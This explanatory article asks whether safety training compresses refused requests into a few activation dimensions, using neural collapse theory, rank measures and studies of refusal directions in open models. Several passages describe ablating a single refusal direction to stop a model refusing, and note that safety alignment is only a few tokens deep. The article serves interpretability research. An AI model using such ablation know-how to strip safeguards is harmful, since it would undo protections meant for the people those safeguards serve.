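# Does Safety Training Collapse Refused Requests into a Few Dimensions, and Does That Make Refusal Brittle?

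## What does refusal training change inside a model, and what would collapse look like?

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. These requests cover subjects as different as fraud, violence, privacy invasion and weapons, but the replies tend to sound alike: an apology, a statement that the model cannot help, and perhaps a sentence of explanation. Researchers have asked whether the training also makes the model represent these requests alike internally, packing them into a few dimensions. A similar pattern appears in image classifiers late in training, when the internal representations of all pictures in one class, such as cats, converge to nearly a single point. This is called neural collapse.

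Depending on only a few dimensions could make refusal either more brittle or more robust. A small disturbance of those dimensions might switch refusal off. But a compact signal that is well separated from everything else in the model might also be harder to confuse. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes something from the vector there and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the result to the vector at that position. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studies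 OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. At a given layer and position, a request is therefore a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a thousand requests form a cloud of a thousand points.

After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token by comparing the final activation with that token's vector in an output matrix. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

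Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only positions at or after the end of the request can reflect all of it. In chat models, a few fixed markers separate the user's message from the reply. Studies of refusal usually take activations from these markers, often from the last one, the decision token, just before the model produces the first word of its answer.

### Many requests, one kind of answer

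In its simplest form, refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusal answers, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Training raises the probability of each token in the refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists other common ways to train the same behaviour: reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI (where the feedback comes from a model applying written principles) and preference optimisation, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

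In the safety dataset built for *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), every harmful query gets a refusal from a list of templates, such as "I can't assist with that" and "I must decline that request". The templates were included to add stylistic variety, but the reply doesn't depend on the topic of the request, so requests about forgery and explosives get refusals from the same list.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested how easily a model learns such a mapping. The experiment paired harmful prompts with three kinds of training target: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence that was fluent but unrelated to the request, and safety replies written for each prompt. The model learned the fixed refusal and the irrelevant sentence equally fast. Within roughly 100 training steps, it reproduced either one almost word for word on harmful prompts, including ones it had not trained on. Training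 on the prompt-specific replies did not produce a fixed output. A network can therefore learn a fixed refusal as a near-constant response to a class of inputs, and it only needs to recognize that a request belongs to that class.

Refusals are most alike at the start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared aligned Llama and Gemma models with their unaligned versions and found that their predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Training a model to open with words like "I cannot" is mostly enough to make it refuse, since even an unaligned model will usually continue such an opening as a refusal.

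Developers and experimenters can vary how uniform the refusals in training data are. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of dialogues in which each refusal briefly explains why that particular request is inappropriate. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock statement of refusal from the rationale that follows it, and one variant of its training data replaces the single stock statement with 15 different phrasings.

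There is also direct evidence that the training builds something new. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the direction that separates refused from accepted requests in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with the direction that the same contrast yields in the base model, before any refusal training. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Random directions with matching variance seldom exceed 0.07. The base model therefore has a weak precursor of the refusal direction, and post-training creates most of the rest.

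This makes compression plausible but does not establish it. A network that doesn't need the subject of a request to refuse it may still represent that subject in its activations.

### The difference in means

The most common tool for looking inside is very simple. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, collect the activations at one layer and position, and average each set. The average of a set is its class mean. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference in means:

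$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The direction of $r$ is the one along which the two sets differ on average, and its length is the distance between their averages. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed such a vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each marker after the instruction, and chose the best candidate by its effect on behaviour. A vector like this is called a refusal direction when it predicts or controls refusal.

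Researchers test a direction $r$ causally by changing a model's activations along it and observing the model's behaviour. They check whether removing the component along $r$ stops refusals, and whether adding $r$ makes the model refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that passes both tests in each of 13 open chat models. This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it is easy to overinterpret.

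Finding "a direction" by subtracting one average from another is no evidence of collapse, because any two clouds of points, such as questions about cooking and questions about gardening, have exactly one difference in means. The calculation would return one vector even if harmful requests filled every available dimension. It also returns one when both samples come from the same population. If we draw 128 points from a round cloud in 2,048 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each dimension, and then draw another 128 from the same cloud, the two averages will lie about 5.7 apart (the square root of 2 × 2,048 / 128). The causal test shows that behaviour depends on this vector, but it doesn't show how the rest of the cloud is arranged either.

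### Neural collapse

Research on classifiers offers a falsifiable definition of collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three standard network architectures on seven standard classification datasets, and kept training after the training error reached zero. In that late phase, the last-layer activations settled into a rigid pattern. Below, $h$ is the last-layer activation of an example, $C$ is the number of classes, $\mu_c$ is the mean activation of class $c$, $\mu_G$ is the average of the class means, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weight vector and offset that the final classifier uses to score class $c$. The pattern has four properties.

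1. NC1, the collapse of within-class variability. Every example moves onto its class mean. If $\Sigma_W$ is the average of $(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top$ over all examples, then $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
2. NC2, the symmetric arrangement of the means. Seen from $\mu_G$, all class means are equally far away, $\|\mu_c-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\| \to 0$, and every pair forms the same angle, with cosine $-1/(C-1)$. The name for this shape is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
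3. NC3, self-duality. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the centred class means. With the vectors $w_c$ as the columns of $A$ and the vectors $\mu_c-\mu_G$ as the columns of $M$, and with both matrices scaled to the same size, $A/\|A\|_F - M/\|M\|_F \to 0$.
4. NC4, the nearest-mean rule. The classifier's choice comes to agree with picking the closest class mean: $\arg\max_c (w_c^\top h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$.

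The angles between $C$ vectors are as wide as possible when every pair has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. Three class means then form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane, and four form a regular tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. In general, the centred means span exactly $C-1$ dimensions and are spread equally across them.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list the conditions under which the pattern appears: few enough classes for the space (at most one more than its number of dimensions), the same number of examples in each class, labels without noise, and training continued well past zero error. They point out that next-token prediction meets none of these. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the collapse in a ResNet18 network on the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures,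 but found that the collapse did not occur on test images the network had not seen. Researchers making claims about refused requests should therefore state whether those requests were in the model's training data, though outsiders usually cannot tell for released models.

Now apply the definition to two classes, harmful and harmless. The average of the class means is their midpoint, $\mu_G = (\mu_1+\mu_2)/2$, so

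$$\mu_1-\mu_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1-\mu_2), \qquad \mu_2-\mu_G = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

With two classes, the centred means have equal length and point in opposite directions. Their cosine is −1, which is the value $-1/(C-1)$ that NC2 requires when $C=2$. They span one dimension, which is the direction of the difference in means. This is true of any two sets of points with different averages, whether or not they come from a trained network. NC2 therefore always holds for two classes, and observing it provides no information.

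Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proved a version of this for any number of classes. Centred vectors sum to zero, and squaring that sum shows that the average cosine between pairs is $-1/(K-1)$ for any $K$ centred vectors of equal length, whatever their arrangement. An average near that value therefore follows from arithmetic alone, and Abrahao withdrew his earlier claims that relied on it. The informative quantity is the spread of the cosines around their average, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, measure for a classifier's weight vectors. With two classes there is only one pair, so there is no spread. For a comparison of harmful with harmless requests, the main question is therefore NC1, whether the activations of harmful requests cluster around their mean.

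Bunching has to be measured relative to something, usually the distance between the classes, because changing the units could shrink any cloud of points. The usual measure is the average scatter of two classes around their own means, divided by the squared distance between those means. This ratio goes to zero under full collapse. Wu and Papyan use a variant with an extra power of the distance.

The prediction also depends on what counts as a class. Suppose there are eleven classes, ten for the categories of refused requests and one for harmless requests. Perfect neural collapse would then give eleven tight clusters in ten dimensions, all equally far apart and as widely separated as geometry allows. Fraud and violence would be as distinct from each other as either is from harmless requests. If there are only two classes, refuse and comply, perfect collapse would put every harmful request at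 a single point, and no trace of its category would survive at that layer. People who worry that refusal training erases distinctions have this two-class picture in mind.

### How to count dimensions

Real activations never lie exactly in a few dimensions, so researchers use graded counts of dimensions. These counts use the variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of a cloud of points along its principal directions (the perpendicular axes along which it varies most, next most and so on).

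Stable rank compares the total with the largest. For a matrix $M$ whose rows are the data points it is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2},$$

the sum of the squares of all the entries divided by the squared size along the strongest direction. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, as the textbook treatment in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) shows. For centred data it equals $\sum_i\lambda_i/\lambda_1$. The participation ratio is

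$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $n$ of the variances are equal and the others are zero, the measure equals $n$, and if one of those $n$ shrinks a little, the measure falls slightly below $n$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) therefore describes it as a softer version of rank.

Two papers can report an "effective rank" for the same model and mean different quantities. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) follows Roy and Vetterli's 2007 definition, which is the exponential of an entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_k\lambda_k$. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the term for the participation ratio, and *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes that it has also been used for stable rank.

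Suppose a cloud has a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another. Its participation ratio is $(9+1)^2/(81+1) = 100/82$, or about 1.22, which is a little more than one dimension, as expected for a long, thin ellipse. The stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.11, and the entropy version gives 1.38. These measures are close here, but they differ greatly when a cloud has one strong direction and a long tail of weak ones, because the entropy version gives the tail more weight.

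| Cloud | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances of 9 and 1 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| One variance of 50, a hundred of 0.5 | 2 | 3.96 | 20 |
| A hundred variances of 0.25, centred | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same cloud, shifted by 10 and not centred | 1.25 | 1.55 | 4.1 |

The bottom two rows of the table describe the same cloud, and they show the most important mistake to avoid when studying refusal, which is to read a large shift in the mean as a loss of variation. In this example, the harmless mean is at the origin, and the harmful requests are scattered around a point 10 units away with a variance of 0.25 in each of 100 dimensions. Measured from the harmless mean, the average squared length of a harmful activation is 125, with 100 from the shift and 100 × 0.25 from the scatter. The direction of the shift accounts for 100.25 of that, so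 the stable rank is 125/100.25, or about 1.25, which looks like one dimension plus a little noise. Subtracting the harmful requests' own mean instead preserves every difference between them and leaves equal variance in all 100 dimensions, for a participation ratio of 100.

Both numbers are correct. The uncentred one measures how large the shift shared by all the requests is relative to their differences from one another, while the centred one measures how many dimensions those differences occupy. If a paper reports the uncentred figure as the dimensionality of harmful requests, that figure mostly reflects the difference between the two means. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which measures the variety of model outputs, centres its data first because "the mean direction dominates the uncentered spectrum".

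Labunets subtracts the harmless mean from each harmful activation but leaves the harmful mean in place, so the average row of the resulting matrix is the refusal direction. For sets of 60 harmful prompts in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, the matrix's stable rank is around 1 to 3. This is a sensible way to measure how much of the displacement a single vector accounts for, but it doesn't show that the 60 requests in a set differ from one another in only one to three ways.

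A small sample also lowers the count. Sixty points can span at most 59 dimensions around their own mean, and a sample of 60 from the cloud with 100 equal variances would have a participation ratio of about 37. The choice of token position matters too. Reblitz-Richardson found participation ratios at the decision token of 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B. At positions inside the text, in the same layers, the ratio was above 33 in Qwen and higher still in OLMo and Llama. Because ratios are generally low at the decision token, a low ratio there for harmful requests means little without a comparison to harmless requests or to the same model before refusal training.

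### Four things that can be low-dimensional

"Refusal is low-dimensional" can be a statement about four different objects, and each of them needs its own measurement.

One is the cloud of activations that harmful requests produce. Its dimension reflects how the requests differ from one another, and the centred participation ratio is a reasonable measure of it. NC1 concerns this cloud.

Another is the set of category directions. Subtracting the harmless mean from the mean activation of each refused category gives fraud, violence and privacy violation a vector each. If these vectors are all parallel, the model displaces every category in the same direction. The centring trap applies here too, because a large shared part can make distinct vectors look nearly parallel. Suppose there are eight categories, and each category's vector is a shared part of length 10 plus a private part of length 3,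 with the eight private parts spread symmetrically and at right angles to the shared one. Any two category vectors then have a cosine of 0.91, even though the private parts fill seven dimensions and the category means lie about 4.5 units apart. If the scatter within each category has a standard deviation of 0.5 in any direction, as in the earlier example, the categories would be trivial to tell apart. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) studies a residual for each category alongside a general harm direction, which is the right way to pose the problem.

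The control subspace is the set of directions along which changing the activations changes whether the model refuses. Finding it requires intervening on the activations, not just observing how they are distributed. Suppose the model in the running example refuses whenever an activation has moved more than 5 units along the shared direction. Control is then one-dimensional, although the requests vary in a hundred dimensions and the categories in seven. The directions with the most variance also need not have the most influence on refusal. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal direction among the lowest tenth of directions ranked by variance, so an analyst who kept only the leading principal directions could well have discarded it. Labunets similarly notes that a layer's stable rank alone doesn't show how strongly its refusal direction affects behaviour.

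Finally, refusal training changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the difference between a weight matrix after training and the same matrix before. We can also compute a participation ratio for $\Delta W$, using its squared singular values. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) defines the ratio separately for weights and for activations, and the two can differ. If $\Delta W$ has rank one, it has the form $uv^\top$ and changes the layer's output for an input $x$ by $u(v^\top x)$, which always lies along $u$ but varies in amount with the input. Such an edit can add a refusal signal in a single direction while preserving the existing variation in the activations. Conversely, training may change the weights in hundreds of small ways that all act on a single direction controlling refusal.

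The answer can therefore be "yes" for one of these objects and "no" for another, even in the same model at the same layer. The control subspace can be one-dimensional even if the cloud has not shrunk at all. The cloud could also shrink at the decision token while two or three separate directions could each still trigger a refusal.

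## Does the theory of neural collapse predict it for refusals?

If every refusal opens the same way, the theory allows harmful requests to bunch together, but only at the decision token, just before the reply starts. It does not allow this while the model is still reading the request, or where the wording of the reply depends on what the user asked. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on a model before and after refusal training, so the argument relies on theory, language models without such training, and ordinary classifiers.

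### The four conditions

The four conditions for neural collapse are few classes, equal class sizes, consistent labels and long training past zero error. Next-token prediction on ordinary text meets none of them. Refusal training comes closer, though how close depends on what counts as a class.

Refusal training can meet the theory's condition on the number of classes, even though language models have far too many classes if every token counts as one. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and its activations have only a few thousand dimensions. But few of those tokens ever begin a reply to a harmful request, and if the classes are just "refuse" and "comply", there are two.

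Safety training data usually doesn't meet the balance condition. In the main fine-tuning experiments of *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, for instance, the training data combined 9,000 harmless instructions with 1,000 harmful ones. Imbalance mainly affects NC2. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reviews theoretical work in which unequal classes settle into a distorted version of the symmetric arrangement, with angles that depend on each label's frequency. Imbalance is not a major obstacle to NC1, because each class can still bunch around its own mean.

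Consistent labels are much easier to get with a single fixed refusal than in ordinary text. Wu and Papyan cite a set of children's stories in which over half of the sequences start with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continue with a comma, so no model can always predict the next token from those four words. Refusal data has a similar ambiguity if the openings are drawn at random from a list, or if similar borderline requests are refused in one example and answered in another.

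The condition about long training is the hardest to judge. Models learn a fixed refusal quickly, so the rest of training continues past zero error on the opening of the reply. But a fine-tuning run may pass over its data only a few times. The small transformers in *Structure Before Collapse* ended up close to collapse after 10,000 epochs (full passes over the data).

### What 230 small language models showed

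Wu and Papyan tested how far language models move towards collapse even though its conditions aren't met. They trained 230 transformers, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models differed in width (64 to 1,024 numbers per activation), depth (1 to 12 layers) and length of training (1, 3 or 10 epochs). They treated each of the 29,233 distinct tokens in the stories as a class, whose members were the last-layer activations at the positions where that token came next.

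The scatter within classes fell relative to the distances between classes as the models grew wider and trained longer. The class means spread more evenly over a sphere, but the angles between pairs of means became less uniform in larger models, so the models did not reach the equal angles that NC2 requires. The output vectors never lined up with the class means as NC3 requires. The evidence for NC4 was stronger, because picking the nearest class mean agreed with the model's own prediction far more often than chance, and more often in larger models.

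Some of these properties were also correlated with better predictions on new text. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, the NC1 measure accounted for about 19% of the variation in validation loss, and NC4 for about 49%.

The fall in scatter may partly come from how it was measured. Wu and Papyan divided the scatter by the fourth power of the distance between class means, where the standard measure uses the square. Abrahao used the same version in an earlier draft and found a 145-fold improvement as Pythia models grew. But scatter is a squared length, so dividing it by a fourth power gives a result that shrinks whenever activations get larger overall. Abrahao traced a factor of 64 to the largest model's activations having eight times as many dimensions as the smallest's. With the standard ratio, which doesn't change with overall scale, the trend was flat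 or slightly reversed. Wu and Papyan report that class means lie farther from their centre in wider models, so the standard ratio would probably weaken their trend too.

Their experiments also stop at pretraining, before any of the stages at which models learn to refuse.

### Why language models keep their scatter

Wu and Papyan's results look like a collapse that began and did not finish. Abrahao argues that it cannot finish, because the remaining scatter is where the model stores context. He ran 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on Wikipedia text and took activations from the layer before the last. As in the TinyStories experiment, he sorted them by the token that came next. He then clustered the tokens into ten broad categories and split the total variance into three parts:

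- within a token: how much the activations that precede the same word differ from one another;
- token identity: how far the mean for that word lies from the mean of its category;
- between categories: how far the category means lie from the overall mean.

In Pythia-6.9B, the three shares were 88.5%, 5.1% and 6.4%. The within-token share, which would be zero under full collapse, was between 79% and 91% in 13 of the 14 models. The exception was GPT-2 XL at 69%, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case because its category means lie almost on one line. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size, although the largest model had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

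Abrahao also proved that some scatter is unavoidable, in the simplest case of a category with two tokens, $a$ and $b$. Given that one of the two comes next, the model chooses $a$ with probability

$$q(h) = \sigma(u^\top h + \text{constant}),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $u$ is the difference between the output vectors of the two tokens, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Let $R$ be an upper limit on the length of $u$, and let $\bar q$ be the average of $q(h)$ over contexts. Let $I$ be the information that the context carries about which of the two tokens comes next, measured as the average divergence of $q(h)$ from $\bar q$. Finally, let $D$ be the scatter, the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Then

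$$D \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\; I.$$

The proof has three steps. First, if the context is informative, the probability must vary across contexts, with $\mathrm{Var}(q) \ge \bar q(1-\bar q)\,I$. Second, the slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so the variance of the score behind the probability must be at least 16 times as large, $\mathrm{Var}(u^\top h) \ge 16\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$. Third, the score depends on the context only through the activation, so the activations must vary too, with $R^2 D \ge \mathrm{Var}(u^\top h)$.

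Suppose, for example, that the model gives $a$ a probability of 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, and that $u$ has length 1. The context then carries 0.368 nats of information, about half a bit, and the formula requires a scatter of at least 1.47. The scatter must in fact be at least 4.83, because the scores have to be 2.2 and −2.2 to produce those two probabilities.

The bound is loose in real models too. Abrahao checked 286 pairs of tokens in four models, and the median variance of the score was 21 times the minimum the bound allows. Still, the variance increased with the information, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For categories with more than two tokens, he only conjectures a bound, which he expects to be at least 10,000 times weaker for a category of 500 tokens. He has not measured instruction-tuned models.

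### What the floor implies for refusals

Abrahao does not discuss refusals. What follows is an inference from his theorem that no experiment has yet confirmed.

If every refusal opens with the same token, a harmful request carries no information about which token comes next, so $I$ and the floor are both zero. Every harmful request could then have an identical last-layer activation at the decision token, and the model would predict the first token of its refusal just as well. The same holds if refusals in the training data open with "Sorry" or "I" at random, because the request does not affect which one appears.

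The model could also collapse refused requests at the last layer without losing information about them. Its last-layer activation at the decision token is used only to predict the next token, and later positions can still get information about the request from the activations of earlier layers. A model could therefore give requests about fraud and violence the same last-layer activation at that token and still mention fraud ten words later.

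*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compared the first five words of replies to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, half of the replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most common opening accounted for over 20%. For harmless instructions, the most common opening accounted for around 1%. The first token must be at least as uniform as the first five words, so the premise holds for roughly half or more of Llama's replies to harmful instructions. If the other openings depend on the request, $I$ is above zero and some scatter must remain.

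Harmful requests also can't share a single point if the model is surer about refusing some than others. A request that it refuses 60% of the time needs a different activation from one that it always refuses, since the same activation would give the same probabilities.

At other token positions, the minimum variation among activations is well above zero. If a refusal explains what is wrong with a particular request, many of the words in the explanation depend on that request, so the activations that produce them have to differ between requests. Within the request itself, the model is predicting ordinary text, and Abrahao found that context accounts for most of the variance in that setting. An average of activations over all the tokens of a prompt therefore comes mostly from positions where this theory gives no reason to expect collapse.

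A floor of zero only permits collapse, but *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why training might cause it. In its analysis, contexts followed by the same set of next tokens end up with activations that point in the same direction, even when the frequencies of those tokens differ. The experiment that showed this used a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of only 104 tokens, trained until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value.

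If the result applied to refusals, all requests whose responses have the same possible openings would share a common direction. Gradients from repeated refusals may also push activations toward that direction. But the analysis assumes that activations have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, which is false for large language models. It also assumes that training can move each context's activation freely, regardless of its text. In a real network, the more similar two inputs are, the more similar their activations tend to be.

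### Differences that survive a shared label

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, measured how much of the input survives. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it made no errors on its training pictures. The network collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures of NC1 and NC2.

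But each cluster still contained two smaller ones. Yang and colleagues split every cluster in two with an algorithm that didn't use the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. It identified the original ten classes in new pictures with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 epochs.

A model that learns to refuse both fraud and violence resembles a network that learns one label for airplanes and dogs. The activations for refused requests could pass a test for collapse because their scatter is tiny compared with their distance from harmless requests, but a simple classifier could still use that scatter to distinguish fraud from violence. A low NC1 value is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the distinction.

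The analogy has limits. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with its natural groupings, it blended some similar classes, such as crabs with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles, but kept bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses and trains. Two kinds of fraud might blend the same way. The smaller clusters also appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, another standard design, so they are not a general property of neural networks.

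*Structure Before Collapse* trained small transformers on artificial languages, and its results suggest that training time also matters. In the simplest language, each input had a colour and a shape, and each of the eight combinations had its own label. After 30 epochs, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar activations, though nothing in the labels connected them. By 10,000 epochs this similarity had faded, and the activations mainly reflected the labels. The label pattern was generally strongest near the output, while earlier layers could keep the similarities in meaning.

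Real pretraining seems to end differently from training on artificial languages. In Pythia models, Abrahao found that the between-category share of variance peaked within the first thousand steps, dropped, and then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. It is unclear which pattern refusal training would follow. Training on the artificial languages repeats the same 800 to 10,000 examples thousands of times, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when a model sees each example only once.

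### Ordinary fine-tuning may be too short

The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They suspected that collapse explained why some classifiers do badly on minority groups in the data, so they checked whether it occurs in ordinary training. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on two image datasets, and BERT-Base, an older language model, on two text datasets. One of the text tasks, CivilComments, was to label online comments as toxic or not. This task is a fairly good stand-in for refusal training, since a pretrained language model learns to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable classes.

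Their measure of NC1, which compares the scatter within classes with the spread of the class means, fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The values for training data and new data were within a factor of ten of each other.

This counts against the idea that fine-tuning on two classes automatically produces collapse. It is weaker evidence about the decision token, because Hill and colleagues appear to have joined the activations of all 220 token positions into one long vector. Their activations for CivilComments have 168,960 dimensions, which is exactly 220 times the 768 that BERT-Base uses for each token. Most of those positions belong to the comment itself, where we would expect scatter because of the information floor. The activations at the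 one position that the classifier uses could have collapsed without much effect on the overall measurement. The experiment also covers only NC1.

### What a direct test would need

As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure all four properties of neural collapse before and after refusal training. The closest, by Labunets, relates the variety of refusals in the training data to the stable rank of harmful activations, but stable rank is not one of the four properties.

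A proper test would compare the same model just before and just after refusal training. It would need pairs of harmful and harmless requests that match in subject, length and phrasing, since otherwise the activations may separate by style. Each refused category should have the same number of requests. Some requests should come from the training data and others should be new to the model, because image classifiers have shown collapse on images they were trained on but not on new ones.

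| Property | Classes to compare | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Refused and answered; also each refused category | Scatter within classes divided by the squared distance between their means |
| NC2 | Harmless requests and at least two refused categories | Spread of the lengths and of the pairwise cosines of the centred means |
| NC3 | Refused and answered | Alignment of the difference in means with the difference between the output vectors for refusing and helpful openings |
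| NC4 | Refused and answered | How often the nearest class mean matches what the model actually does |

NC3 and NC4 apply only to the choice between refusing and answering, because the model has no output vector for a category of request such as "fraud" or "violence". The average cosine would be useless as a test of NC2, because centring alone determines its value. Abrahao rechecked the average he had reported for ten categories of tokens and found that random groupings of the same tokens scored as well or better.

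The test would also need a standard for what counts as collapse. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that the measures never reach exactly zero in real networks and that they have different scales. In its experiments, the lowest values for NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while NC1 could be ten times smaller. It therefore compares each value with the value at the start of training and with the lowest value in any run. For refusals, the starting value would come from the model before refusal training, and the lowest value could come from a copy trained for a very long time on one fixed refusal.

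Two more copies would help to isolate the cause. Both would train on the same requests for the same number of steps, one with uniform refusals and the other with replies written for each request. If the inference from the information floor is right and training pushes activations together, NC1 should fall most at the decision token of the copy with uniform refusals, less in the other copy, and hardly at all at positions inside the request.

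## How does training on repeated refusals concentrate activations?

The information floor allows refused requests to share an activation, but it doesn't explain why training would push them together. Labunets proposes that the push comes from the first word of the refusal. If every refusal in the training data opens with the same token, every example pulls the model's activations in much the same direction.

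### The pull from one token

For the first token of a refusal, supervised training lowers the loss $-\log p_r$, where $r$ is the token in the training example and $p_r$ is the probability the model gives it. Let $h$ be the last-layer activation at the decision token, and let $W$ be the output matrix, with one column $w_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. Let $p$ be the list of the model's probabilities for all tokens, and $e_r$ a list with a 1 at token $r$ and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is then

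$$g = W(p - e_r) = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k .$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls $h$ toward the vector of the refusal token and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by what the model currently predicts. Collecting the terms for $r$ gives

$$-g = (1-p_r)\,w_r - \sum_{k\neq r} p_k w_k .$$

The term with $w_r$ points the same way for every example with that opener, whether the request is about fraud or explosives. As the model learns and the refusal token's probability rises from 1% to 99%, the term shrinks from 99% of its full strength to 1%, so further training on an opener the model has already learned adds little.

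The other term depends on the request, so it could spread the pulls over different directions, but only to a limited extent. If we stack the rows $p - e_r$ for all examples into a matrix, the entry for $r$ in each row is $-(1-p_r)$. The other entries are positive and add up to $1-p_r$, so their squares add up to at most $(1-p_r)^2$. At least half of the matrix's total squared size therefore lies along one direction, and its stable rank is at most 2, whatever the model predicts. Multiplying by $W$ can change the stable rank, because token vectors differ in length and some are similar to one another.

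### Counting openers

To measure variety in the training data, Labunets stacks the rows $e_{r_i}$, one for the first token of each refusal, into a matrix $E_r$ and proves that

$$\mathrm{sr}(E_r) = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that open with token $k$. The proof is brief. Each of the $N$ rows contains a single 1, so the squares add up to $N$. No refusal has two first tokens, so the columns are at right angles to each other, and the squared size along the strongest direction is the number of refusals with the commonest opener.

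The stable rank here is the number of refusals divided by the number that start with the most common opening word. If 90 of 100 refusals start with the same word, the stable rank is 100/90, or 1.11. If ten opening words are equally common, it is 10. If 50 refusals start with "I" and the other 50 each start with a different word, it is 2, even though there are 51 opening words.

The lemma counts tokens rather than phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* lists "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" as typical openings. A dataset with only these openings would have a stable rank of 1, because they all begin with "I". This also makes it hard to predict how a change in refusal style affects the stable rank. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds that recent frontier models apologise much less when they refuse, but a model that drops "I'm sorry" and opens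 every refusal with "I can't" gains no variety in its first token.

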